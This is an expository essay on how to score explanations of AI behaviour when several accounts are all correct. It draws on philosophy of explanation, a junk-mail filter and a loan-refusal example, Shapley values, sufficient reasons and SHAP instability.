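# Scoring AI explanations when several different accounts are all correct

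## When more than one explanation is correct

An explanation of an AI system's behaviour is an account of why or how the system produced a particular output. Developers use explanations to find faults, and auditors use them to check that a decision followed the rules. Explanations can be wrong, so researchers also score them. This practice is fairly new. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining models, and a third of them offered only individual examples as evidence that the method worked. Many scores compare an explanation with a right answer. But one piece of behaviour can have several right answers, and a score based on only one of them will mark down other true explanations.

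Suppose a junk-mail filter gives a message 4 points for a link to a known scam site and 3 points for a request for payment in gift cards, and moves the message to the junk folder when the total reaches 6. A message with both signs gets 7 points and goes to junk. "The message links to a known scam site" and "The message asks for payment in gift cards" are both true explanations, since the total would have been 3 without the link and 4 without the request, both below 6.

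Suppose someone grades explanations of this decision automatically. The answer key contains only the explanation about the link, and the score is the share of an explanation's words that also occur in the key. The explanation about the link gets 8 out of 8. The one about gift cards gets 2 out of 8, for "the" and "message", and fails. The false sentence "The message links to a known news site" gets 7 out of 8.

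### Networks, activations and reasoning text

Few modern systems keep such a readable list of points. Current general-purpose AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of connected processing units, loosely inspired by the cells of a brain. The units are called neurons, and the strength of a connection between two of them is a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. An activation is the number a neuron produces for one input. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Researchers with access to a network can read all of these numbers, but they cannot tell from the numbers alone why a message went to junk.

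A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to write, translate or summarise. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, works out 13 cm with the Pythagorean theorem, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. This text reads like an explanation of the answer, but it is one only if the written steps played a part in how the model arrived at 30.

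### Truth, conviction and coverage

The explanandum, the thing to be explained, must be precise enough to determine what would count as an answer. "The filter's behaviour" is too vague, but "Why did this message go to junk and not to the inbox?" is precise enough. Asking why it went to junk and not straight to deletion is a different question, because the answer to a why-question depends partly on the alternatives being considered, which philosophers call its contrast class. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of explaining neural networks, argues that no single explanation of a network is the correct one, since the right type of description depends on one's purpose. But once researchers have fixed the questions, the admissible forms of answer and the measure of error, which explanation is best becomes an objective matter, and a false answer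 to any legitimate question is still unacceptable.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's behaviour, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating the two because earlier work had often conflated them, and an explanation can have either property without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

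Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines apply to scoring. The first is that people should not grade faithfulness by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. The second is that grading should not rely on answers that people supply, because these reflect ideas about what the model *should* do. Both methods, they argue, measure plausibility instead. The junk filter avoids this problem only because it is a toy model, simple enough that anyone can read its points and write the answer key from them. For a large neural network, the key usually comes from what someone expects the model to do.

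An explanation is more complete when it covers more of what produced the behaviour. In the courtroom terms Nauta and colleagues use, a correct explanation gives nothing but the truth, and a complete one gives the whole truth. Both explanations of the junk-mail decision are true but incomplete. Nauta and colleagues also want completeness balanced against length, since a printout of every operation in a network would be complete but useless.

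Barez and colleagues make completeness one of four conditions for faithfulness, along with the stated steps mattering to the conclusion, the conclusion depending on those steps, and the reasoning being sound. By that definition, "The message links to a known scam site" is unfaithful because it omits a factor without which the message would have stayed in the inbox. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating omission as unfaithfulness. They argue that a network spreads its computation over many units at once, so describing it in prose requires compression and selection. An explanation can therefore omit an influence and still be accurate about what it includes.

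The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Barez and colleagues ask only for the critical internal operations and describe reasoning text that omits a memorised shortcut as lossy rather than false. The separate definitions are more useful for scoring, because a grader who merges them gives the same low mark to someone who mentions only the link and someone who makes up a blocked sender.

### Five situations

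Several explanations of one output can all look right for quite different reasons:

- The accounts answer different questions: an engineer learns that the total reached 7, and an auditor learns that the filter followed the company's mail policy.
- The accounts describe different parts of one whole: with the limit at 6, the link and the gift-card request each supplied points that the total needed.
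- The accounts name causes that are each sufficient: had the limit been 3, either sign alone would have sent the message to junk.
- The accounts describe one process at different levels of detail: "the message showed enough signs of fraud" and "4 plus 3 is more than 6" refer to the same calculation.
- The accounts are incompatible but fit the same evidence: one analyst says that a filter reacts only to the words "gift cards", another says that it reacts only to unknown senders, and every message on record with those words came from an unknown sender.

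When several people depend on one system, they have different questions. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for anomalies in drone pictures, such as a bus travelling on a bike path. The operator wants to know how the scene departs from normal patterns. The developer asks how the model came to detect it as an anomaly, and may get highlighted regions of the image as an answer. A field agent needs to know what the situation is and how to respond, while an auditor asks whether the decision complied with policy and was reached in a valid way. A good answer to the developer would be marked wrong if it were scored against an answer key written for the operator. The field agent's question is hardly about the model, so most of the answer to it should not be scored on faithfulness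 to the model's computation.

Explanations that cover different parts of a whole or give different levels of detail cause relatively few problems, because they can be combined. Someone who hears about the link and then about the gift cards learns more without having to revise anything. In the triangle example, "the model used the Pythagorean theorem" and "the model took the square root of 25 plus 144" can both be accurate, so a grader who accepts only one of them is scoring the level of detail rather than accuracy.

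An outcome is overdetermined when it has more than one cause and each is sufficient to produce it. The usual way to show that a cause mattered is to remove it and see the outcome change, but removing only one of these causes leaves the outcome the same. Still, with the limit at 3, "the link was enough" and "the request was enough" are both true.

The two analysts are in a worse position. Each says the filter reacts *only* to one thing, so at most one of them is right. Both may be wrong, since the filter could be reacting to some third thing that these messages share. Yet both accounts match every message on record. This is non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations satisfy the same criteria, so the criteria cannot distinguish between them. New evidence could help, such as a message about gift cards from an old friend. Counting how many accounts pass the existing test does not help,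 because several can pass whether all of them are correct or none is.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists overdetermination as a source of non-identifiability, and the two often occur together in neural networks, where several pathways may do the same job. But overdetermination leads to non-identifiability only with the added claim that one pathway is *the* mechanism. A researcher who claims this contradicts everyone who found a different sufficient pathway, while one who reports only a sufficient pathway contradicts nobody.

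### Three kinds of scoring

Single-reference scoring compares an explanation with one accepted answer, called the reference, by checking for an exact match or measuring similarity. BLEU and ROUGE, two widely used measures for generated text, count shared words and word sequences in a more refined way than the eight-word example above. BERTScore instead compares numerical representations of the words. Researchers have known about the weakness of using a single reference for some time. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) urged care in collecting reference answers because there may be other valid explanations, and *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) similarly notes that different people may explain the same observation differently.

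Multiple-reference scoring compares an explanation with a set of accepted answers, and the score depends on how the comparison is made. If we add the sentence about gift cards to the junk-mail key and grade that sentence again, it now gets 8 out of 8 by best match. By average match it gets 5 out of 8, the mean of 8 and 2, because it loses marks for not matching the other true explanation. By coverage it matches one reference out of two, and only an explanation that includes both signs gets full marks. Best match therefore suits a question that any one true reason can adequately answer. Coverage comes closer to measuring completeness, provided that the set of references is complete. People have to write and check the references, and *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) points out that the quality of such scores depends heavily on how good and how numerous the references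 are.

Reference-free scoring tests an explanation without comparing it to an answer key. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models infer explanations, recommends it where a correct explanation can take several valid forms and matching against a key would understate the range of acceptable answers. Some of the tests it describes score explanations on qualities such as simplicity or predictive usefulness. Others are pass/fail. In one type of logic puzzle, for example, the task is to propose a missing fact that makes a conclusion follow from given rules. Any fact that does this is correct, so there may be several correct answers. An explanation of a neural network, however, is true or false depending on what happened inside the network, and passing a test is only evidence about that.

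Scores that don't compare explanations with a reference can still rest on poor evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. A score based on users' performance would reward these explanations, even though none of them is faithful. Human expectations can also influence reference-free scores, because researchers commonly judge such scores by how strongly they correlate with human ratings. If those ratings measure plausibility, a score that correlates well with them may measure plausibility too.

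### Two errors

A score with a pass mark can reject a correct explanation or accept a false one. The table shows which of four explanations of the junk-mail decision pass at each of three pass marks when graded against the single reference about the link. The sender in this example was not on any blocklist.

| Explanation | True? | Words shared with the reference | Pass mark 8 | Pass mark 5 | Pass mark 2 |
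|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message links to a known scam site | Yes | 8 | accept | accept | accept |
| The message asks for payment in gift cards | Yes | 2 | **reject** | **reject** | accept |
| The message links to a known news site | No | 7 | reject | **accept** | **accept** |
| The message comes from a sender you blocked | No | 3 | reject | reject | **accept** |

Bold type marks the errors. The strictest pass mark rejects a true explanation, the loosest accepts every true explanation and both false ones, and the middle one makes both kinds of error. Lowering the pass mark can only add to the accepted explanations, so it can reduce wrongful rejections but can also increase wrongful acceptances. No pass mark avoids both errors as long as some false explanation scores higher than some true one. Fixing this requires a score that ranks the explanations better.

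Adding a second reference improves the ranking here. If the key includes the gift-card sentence and each explanation is scored by its best match, a pass mark of 8 sorts all four explanations correctly. But somebody has to know about the second reason beforehand, and a true explanation can still fail if it is worded differently. "It wants to be paid in gift cards" is true but shares only three words with the nearest reference, the same number as the false sentence about the blocked sender.

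Reference-free tests make the same two errors. Suppose the test measures simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the filter will do with other messages. An observer who has heard only about the link will expect every message with such a link to go to junk. But a message with the link and no other warning sign gets 4 points and stays in the inbox. The prediction fails, so a strict version of the test rejects an explanation that was true of the original message but incomplete. A lenient version, which tolerates some failed predictions, also accepts wrong explanations that happen to predict well on the messages tested.

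Even a seemingly harmless requirement like consistency can have this effect. Nauta and colleagues list consistency, which means giving identical explanations for identical inputs, among twelve desirable properties of explanations. A program that cites the link on Monday and the gift cards on Tuesday for the same message fails this requirement even though both explanations are true, while a program that cites the blocked sender every time passes.

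## What philosophers say about several correct explanations of one event

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined a death on the road that four people explain differently. A physician attributes it to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brakeblock and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. Hanson concluded that an event has as many causes as it has explanations. The four explanations can all be correct, because a careless driver with bad brakes may have crashed at a corner where shrubbery blocked the view, and then bled to death.

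Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) describes a case where a true answer doesn't help the person asking. A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that's where the money is. (The exchange is apocryphal, according to *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*.) The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton's answer, which might help another robber, explains why he robs banks rather than, say, grocers.

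### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) builds a general theory from cases like these. It treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as having three parts:

- The topic, P, is the statement that the questioner wants explained.
- The contrast class, X, contains the topic as well as the alternatives to it.
- The relevance relation, R, settles what kind of factor counts as an answer, such as a preceding event, a motive or a function.

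An answer then has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives it is committed to four things: P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A is relevant in the way R requires.

Whether an answer to a why-question is a good one depends on the contrast class, the alternatives the asker has in mind. For example, "he was hungry" is a good answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" if the asker wants to know why he didn't hand it back to Eve, but not if the asker wants to know why he didn't eat some other fruit, since a pear would also have satisfied his hunger.

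The relevance relation can change while the contrast stays the same. A father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is cheeky if the father wants to know who is coming to visit. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, it is the answer he needs. In both cases the contrast is with the light being off.

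Some why-questions have no answer. Van Fraassen discusses the disease paresis, which only people with untreated syphilis develop, though most of them never get it. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers don't, "he had untreated syphilis" is an answer. But if everyone at the son's country club also had untreated syphilis, there may be no answer to why he got paresis and the others didn't.

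### Three tests of an answer

Van Fraassen is less confident about how to grade answers, but he proposes three tests: how likely the answer is to be true, how far it favours the topic over the other members of the contrast class, and how it compares with other possible answers, including any that would make it irrelevant.

The junk filter from the previous section, which has a limit of 6 points, can serve as an example. The question is why it sent a message with both warning signs, a scam link and a gift-card request, to junk rather than the inbox. Suppose that out of 1,000 messages, 40 have both signs, 10 have only the scam link, 60 have only the gift-card request and 890 have neither. Only the 40 reach the limit, so a message picked at random has a 4% chance of going to junk. Suppose also that 200 of the messages, including all 40 with both signs, come from unknown senders.

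| Answer | True of this message? | Chance of junk, given the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It links to a known scam site | Yes | 40 out of 50, or 80% |
| It asks for payment in gift cards | Yes | 40 out of 100, or 40% |
| It comes from an unknown sender | Yes | 40 out of 200, or 20% |
| It comes from a sender you blocked | No | not needed |

The blocked-sender answer fails because it is false. Each of the other three raises the odds that the message is junk, which start at 1 to 24. The link raises them to 4 to 1, the request to 2 to 3, and the unknown sender to 1 to 4.

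Comparing the answers rules out the unknown sender, which is only correlated with a message going to junk. Every message with both signs goes to junk whoever sent it, so once you know about the signs, knowing the sender doesn't change the chance of junk. Philosophers say that the two signs screen off the sender. Neither sign screens off the other, because the chance of junk is 80% with the link alone and 100% with the request as well, so the comparison keeps both as true reasons.

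The calculation has to ignore the fact that this message went to junk, because otherwise the chance would be 100% before anyone had explained anything. So the grader must choose which background facts to keep, and van Fraassen admits that neither he nor the other theorists he discusses can say much about how to choose. The choice affects the marks. If the grader already takes the gift-card request as given, the link raises the chance of junk from 40% to 100%. If the grader takes the link as given instead, the request raises it only from 80% to 100%.

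A good answer can even make the event it explains less probable. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand possible outcomes, of which ten start with a 9.9% chance each and the other 990 share the remaining 1%. The actual outcome is one of the ten. The answer lowers its chance to 9% and spreads the other 91% evenly over the 999 alternatives, so the actual outcome is now about 99 times as likely as any of them. Van Fraassen doubts that combining all these considerations into a single number has much value, though most automatic scores do this.

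### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that van Fraassen's theory places no limits on the relevance relation. For any two true statements, we can define a relation that holds only between them, which makes one the only possible explanation of the other. In their example, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on some other day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of where the planets were that day would count as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon think we should reject the question because modern science doesn't recognise astral influence.

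Following Alan Richardson, Lloyd and Anderson reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993) that van Fraassen would reject it too. On his theory, accepted science determines which factors are candidates for an explanation, and the questioner's interests only select among these. Kitcher and Salmon had anticipated a restriction like this. They argued that it would commit him to the view that theories have an objective merit beyond fitting the observable facts, which he denies. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can find out which relations are objective only through the theories they accept, so a deeper notion of objectivity would not change which questions anyone rejects or which answers they prefer.

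This seems right about astrology, where the science is settled, but it helps less with neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that mechanistic interpretability, the search for the mechanisms inside trained networks, is often called "pre-paradigmatic", with several basic problems unsolved. Accepted theory therefore gives a grader only limited guidance on which relations inside a network are explanatory. The grader has to decide which relations count before seeing the explanations, because almost any true statement can pass if the relevance relation is chosen to suit it.

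### One causal story

David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is usually enormous, so every explanation people actually give is partial. Peter Railton proposed a similar view in 1981. As Lloyd and Anderson describe it, he imagined an ideal explanatory text containing everything relevant to why an event happened. A statement is explanatory to the extent that it reduces someone's uncertainty about the text's contents, and different sciences can fill in different passages.

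On this view, Hanson's four experts each contribute to one long document. Van Fraassen disagrees. He says their answers in a certain sense cannot be combined, because nobody can hold a thing fixed and vary it at the same time. The planner holds the car's mechanics fixed and says the accident need not have happened if the shrubbery had been lower, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and says the same about better brakes. Van Fraassen also denies that an all-knowing being would have the one complete explanation. It would have the information to answer every question, but information becomes an explanation only when there is a question for it to answer.

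The disagreement matters less for grading than it might seem. "With better brakes the car would have stopped" and "With lower shrubbery the driver would have seen the danger" can both be true of the same accident, because each compares what happened with a different alternative. A set of reference answers can include both if each is listed with its comparison.

An explanation that cites a real cause may still be a poor one for a particular listener. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, model this with a woman, Alice, who comes back from a trip with a tan. She gets a tan if she uses a tanning salon, or if she is in Rome and it is sunny there. Her friend Bob knows this and can see the tan, which leaves him with five possible combinations of salon, Rome and sun. When Alice says "because I was in Rome", only two combinations remain, and it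 was sunny in both, so Bob learns about the weather without her mentioning it. If he had already known about the trip and the sunshine, he would have learned nothing from the same true sentence. Anyone scoring explanations for helpfulness therefore has to specify the audience.

### When one explanation excludes another

In *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989), Jaegwon Kim argued that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. Suppose a man climbs a ladder because he wants to get his hat back from the roof. A physiologist might explain the same movements by earlier events in the man's brain and muscles that were sufficient to produce them. If the physiologist's explanation is complete, it is hard to see what the man's desire contributes.

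Kim considers how the two supposed causes could be related. They may be one event under two descriptions, or one may depend on the other, as the desire may depend on the state of the brain. In either case the explanations aren't independent. If the causes are two parts of a larger sufficient cause, neither explanation is complete. If they are successive links in one chain, the later cause depends on the earlier one. The remaining case is overdetermination, as when two assassins' bullets reach the heart together. Kim suggests that a complete explanation of the death would have to include both bullets.

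His principle therefore excludes less than it first appears to. It doesn't rule out the explanations given by Hanson's experts or the two explanations of the junk-mail decision, because none of these is presented as complete. It does apply when a researcher says that one mechanism fully accounts for a behaviour and a colleague says the same of an unrelated mechanism. The two researchers then have to explain how their accounts fit together.

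Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave one such account in *Program Explanation* (1990). Water boils in a closed glass container and the glass cracks. One explanation is the temperature of the water, and another is that a particular group of molecules struck a particular bond in the glass. The molecules break the glass. The temperature ensures that some molecules will be energetic enough to break it, much as a computer program ensures a result that the machine's electronics then produce. Jackson and Pettit grant Kim that the temperature adds no force of its own. But someone who knows only about those molecules doesn't know that the glass would have cracked without them, because others would soon have hit it.

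Hilary Putnam argued in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) that a higher-level explanation can be better than a lower-level one. In his example, a board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide, and a cubical peg measures fifteen-sixteenths of an inch along each side. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one, because its face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. This explanation needs only the shapes and the fact that the peg and board are rigid. Calculating the path of every atom could give the same result, but Putnam thought that would be a terrible explanation or none at all, because it obscures the relevant facts and does not apply to pegs made of other materials. That seems too harsh as a general verdict, since someone who asks why the peg is rigid does need to hear about its atoms.

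### Levels and pluralism

The vision scientist David Marr, in *Vision* (1982), separated three levels at which one can explain a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the implementation level covers the physical parts. For example, a cash register adds prices, it may add them digit by digit, carrying tens, and it may use cogs or transistors to do so. These three descriptions can all be correct at once.

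Accounts at different levels can still conflict. If the register looks up its totals in a stored table, then "it adds digit by digit" is false, even though "it adds" and the engineer's account of the transistors are both true. A higher-level account is correct only if the lower-level parts actually carry out what it describes.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies Marr's levels to neural networks. The numbers researchers can already read belong to the implementation level, and the explanations they lack belong to the computational and algorithmic levels.

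Explanatory pluralism is the view that a science may need several models or explanations of the same phenomenon. Its defenders disagree about how far these must be combined. Sandra Mitchell, who has studied how insect colonies divide their labour, argues for integration. One model may describe the effect of genetic differences between workers and another the effect of learning. Each can be correct about its own factor, but explaining what happened in an actual colony requires working out how the factors combined. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), is more willing to leave explanations separate. She argues that one event exhibits many causal patterns, and that which pattern explains the event depends on what the audience is trying to understand.

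Williams and colleagues apply pluralism to neural networks. They object to what they call the "One True Decomposition", the assumption that every network has a single natural division into parts, whatever a researcher wants to explain. People worry about a result called feature splitting, which looks like a failure under this assumption. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activations down into features, may find a few broad features or many narrow ones depending on its settings, and there is no principled way to tell which set is right. Biologists don't ask whether organs or cells are the true parts of an animal, and Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

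Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less pluralist. They hold that a network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal explanation of its behaviour on a given range of inputs in terms of its learned internal structure. On their account, an explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the model's, so an explanation that gets the outputs right can still be unfaithful.

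Both papers would rule out an explanation that gets the internal process wrong, but they disagree about cases where several explanations all get it right. A coarse account and a fine one might each match the activations as closely as their level of detail allows, and that match alone would not make either of them *the* explanation. The pluralists seem to have the better case here, though it does not support an account that contradicts the activations.

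### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists virtues from the philosophy of science that a researcher can use to choose between two explanations that really are rivals. It gives a formula for many of these virtues. In the table, E is the explanation, B is the background theory and *k* is a measure of complexity.

| Virtue | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability of the observed data given E |
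| Precision | How sharply E's predictions concentrate on some possible data and rule out the rest |
| Prior | The probability of E given B |
| Co-explanation | How much better E accounts for the observed data together than one item at a time |
| Unification | The same advantage, averaged over data one might observe |
| Fruitfulness | The probability, given E, of data that were not available when someone proposed E |
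| Consistency | Freedom from contradictions |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description given B, or a short program that generates E |
| Falsifiability | Clear predictions that a test could refute |
| Being hard to vary | No small edit to E raises log(accuracy) − *k*(E) |
| Lawfulness | Use of general principles about neural networks |
| Causal mechanism | A step-by-step causal chain leading to the behaviour |

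Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Suppose two copies of a message both go to junk. One explanation gives each copy a 50% chance of going to junk but implies that both must go to the same place, so it gives the pair a probability of 50% too. The explanation gets credit for doubling the 25% that the pair would have if the copies were treated as unrelated.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat falsifiability and a causal mechanism as essential, and give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary when choosing between explanations. Some of these criteria depend on who is using them. An explanation can be described more briefly to someone whose background theory already contains the concepts it needs. The paper also counts usefulness for a task, such as making a model unlearn something, as one kind of fruitfulness, which varies with the task.

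The paper defines virtues as reliable signs of truth. Van Fraassen would disagree about simplicity, which he regards as a reason to use a theory but not to believe it. He finds it absurd to think the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. If he is right, a score that includes simplicity partly rewards explanations for being convenient to use. Fruitfulness is easier to defend as a sign of truth, because successful predictions of new data are evidence on either view.

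### A test for whether two accounts compete

Ranking explanations makes sense only when they are rivals. If two accounts can both be true, choosing the one with more explanatory virtues discards a correct explanation. A grader can check whether two accounts are rivals in four steps.

1. **Write out both questions.** State the topic, the contrast class and the kind of factor wanted. If the questions differ, as the priest's and Sutton's do, grade each account against its own question. Carry on to the next step anyway, since answers to different questions can still disagree about the facts.
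2. **Look for a contradiction.** Note any claim that something is the *only* cause or *the* mechanism, and don't add such a claim where nobody made it. Then look for an input, or a change to the system's internals, for which the accounts imply different results. If there is one, they compete, and that is the experiment to run. If nobody can run it yet, the case is one of non-identifiability, as when incompatible circuits fit a network's behaviour equally well.
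3. **If there is no contradiction, try to join them.** If they describe one process at two levels, check that the lower one carries out the higher one. If the joint account needs no retractions, both can stand, and an account that covers less should lose marks only for completeness.
4. **Check each account against the evidence separately.** "The message links to a known scam site" and "The message comes from a sender you blocked" are perfectly compatible, and the sender was never on the blocklist.

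## A loan refusal with two sufficient reasons

A bank uses a model that refuses a loan if the applicant has a low income or has recently defaulted on a debt. Marta has both problems, so the model refuses her. Either one would have been enough, so the refusal is overdetermined. Several standard ways of measuring how much each factor mattered give different answers here, and all of them are correct.

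The simplest way to score a factor is to change it and see whether the decision changes. If Marta had a good income, the model would still refuse her because of the default, and without the default it would still refuse her because of her income. Each factor therefore scores 0. This means only that neither change would have got Marta the loan on its own, not that the model ignored both factors.

### Dividing the credit

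Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a result among the factors that contributed to it. The calculation starts with an applicant who has a good income and no default, then replaces her features with Marta's one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change it causes in the model's output. As *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) explains, a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

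Acceptance counts as 0 and refusal as 1. If low income is added first, it moves the output from 0 to 1, and the default then adds nothing. In the opposite order, the default gets all the credit. Each factor's average credit over the two orders is one half.

For the general formula, let *v*(*S*) be the output when the features in a set *S* have Marta's values and the others have the comparison applicant's. With *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

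φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. For Marta's income this is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

### What was enough and what would have to change

A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can alter the decision if changed. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that researchers usually look for minimal sets because they consider smaller explanations easier to interpret. Marta's refusal has two minimal sufficient reasons, her low income and her default, but only one minimal contrastive reason, which contains both features because both must change to reverse the refusal.

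A change that reverses the refusal has to break every sufficient reason, because any reason left intact still guarantees the refusal. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) showed that, in general, the full list of minimal sufficient reasons determines the full list of minimal changes, and vice versa.

An officer checking that the refusal followed bank policy needs only one sufficient reason, but Marta needs to know what would have to change for the bank to approve her. If the bank tells her only that her income was too low, it is telling the truth, but a better-paid job alone won't get her the loan.

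### Changing OR to AND

Suppose the bank now refuses only applicants who have both problems. It still refuses Marta, but solving either problem would reverse the decision. When we add her features one at a time, the first now has no effect and the second gets all the credit, so the Shapley values are still one half each.

| Question | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing one factor reverse the refusal? | No: 0 for each | Yes: 1 for each |
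| How much credit does each factor get? | One half | One half |
| What was enough for the refusal? | Low income; recent default | Only the two together |
| What is the least that must change? | Both | Either one |

The halves are correct under both rules because Shapley values must add up to the total change in output, and features that play the same role must get equal shares. But someone who sees only the halves can't tell whether Marta has to solve one problem or two. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out that individual Shapley values cannot show redundancy or synergy between features, but interaction values can. With two features, the interaction is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each one alone. It is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 under OR, where the factors are redundant, and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 under AND, where they work only together.

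The tie also depends on comparing Marta with an applicant who has neither problem. If we instead compare her with a population in which all four combinations of income and default are equally common, the average output is three quarters under OR and one quarter under AND. That leaves one quarter and three quarters, respectively, to divide between the two factors, so each gets one eighth under OR and three eighths under AND. The comparison group works like a contrast class, and an answer key that gives Shapley values without naming the group is incomplete.

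*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs rules under which a feature has a Shapley value of zero even though it belongs to a minimal sufficient reason, and other rules under which a feature has a non-zero value even though it belongs to no such reason. "Refutation" seems too strong, since Shapley values and sufficient reasons measure different things, but these examples are a good reason not to score either kind of explanation by how well it matches the other.

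### Longer lists of reasons

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, describe an applicant, Luna, whom a classifier admits to an academic programme. Luna has applied before, and her hometown is a rich one. Her grades are good, she has held a job, and she got through the entrance exam. Her admission has four minimal sufficient reasons:

- exam, grades and hometown
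- exam, work experience and hometown
- exam, previous application and hometown
- grades, work experience and hometown

The full list shows that the hometown was necessary, because it appears in all four. Such lists can grow exponentially with the number of features, so Darwiche and Ji use a single logical formula, the "complete reason", from which every entry on the list follows. For Marta, the complete reason is "low income or recent default" under the first rule and "low income and recent default" under the second.

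*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant reasons in a list. If the bank's form recorded both monthly and annual income and the model checked each, "monthly income is low" and "annual income is low" would count as separate reasons, although neither can be true without the other.

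### When SHAP results change between runs

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had seen different explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate survey, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or offered no way to resolve the disagreement. The paper measures disagreement in several ways, including the overlap between the top-ranked features. "Low income" and "recent default" have no overlap, so that measure would count them as complete disagreement about Marta even though both are true.

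A single method can also give conflicting results. SHAP is a popular way to estimate Shapley values when there are too many sets of features to try. It fills in the "absent" features from a sample of other people's records, called the background. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each prediction, keeping the model and input the same but drawing a new sample of 100 background records each time. The table gives their results for one type of neural network.

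| Dataset | People tested | Top feature not the same in all five runs | Top feature differs between two runs | Top three differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% | 49% |

On a fourth dataset, about income, the top three differed in 24% of comparisons. The paper's main example is a loan applicant, Alice, whom the model rates a bad risk with 94% probability. One run ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest. Alice is an extreme case, because for the median person in Alice's dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

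Hwang and colleagues call such conflicting explanations "internally valid", which seems too generous. Once the model, the applicant and the background population are fixed, each feature has exactly one Shapley value, so two runs that rank the features differently cannot both be accurate. Much of the disagreement is sampling error. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 background records instead of 100 cut changes in the top three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training records almost eliminated these changes. On German Credit, 9–13% of the top-three rankings still changed for neural networks even with every training record, but SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible sets of its 16 features.

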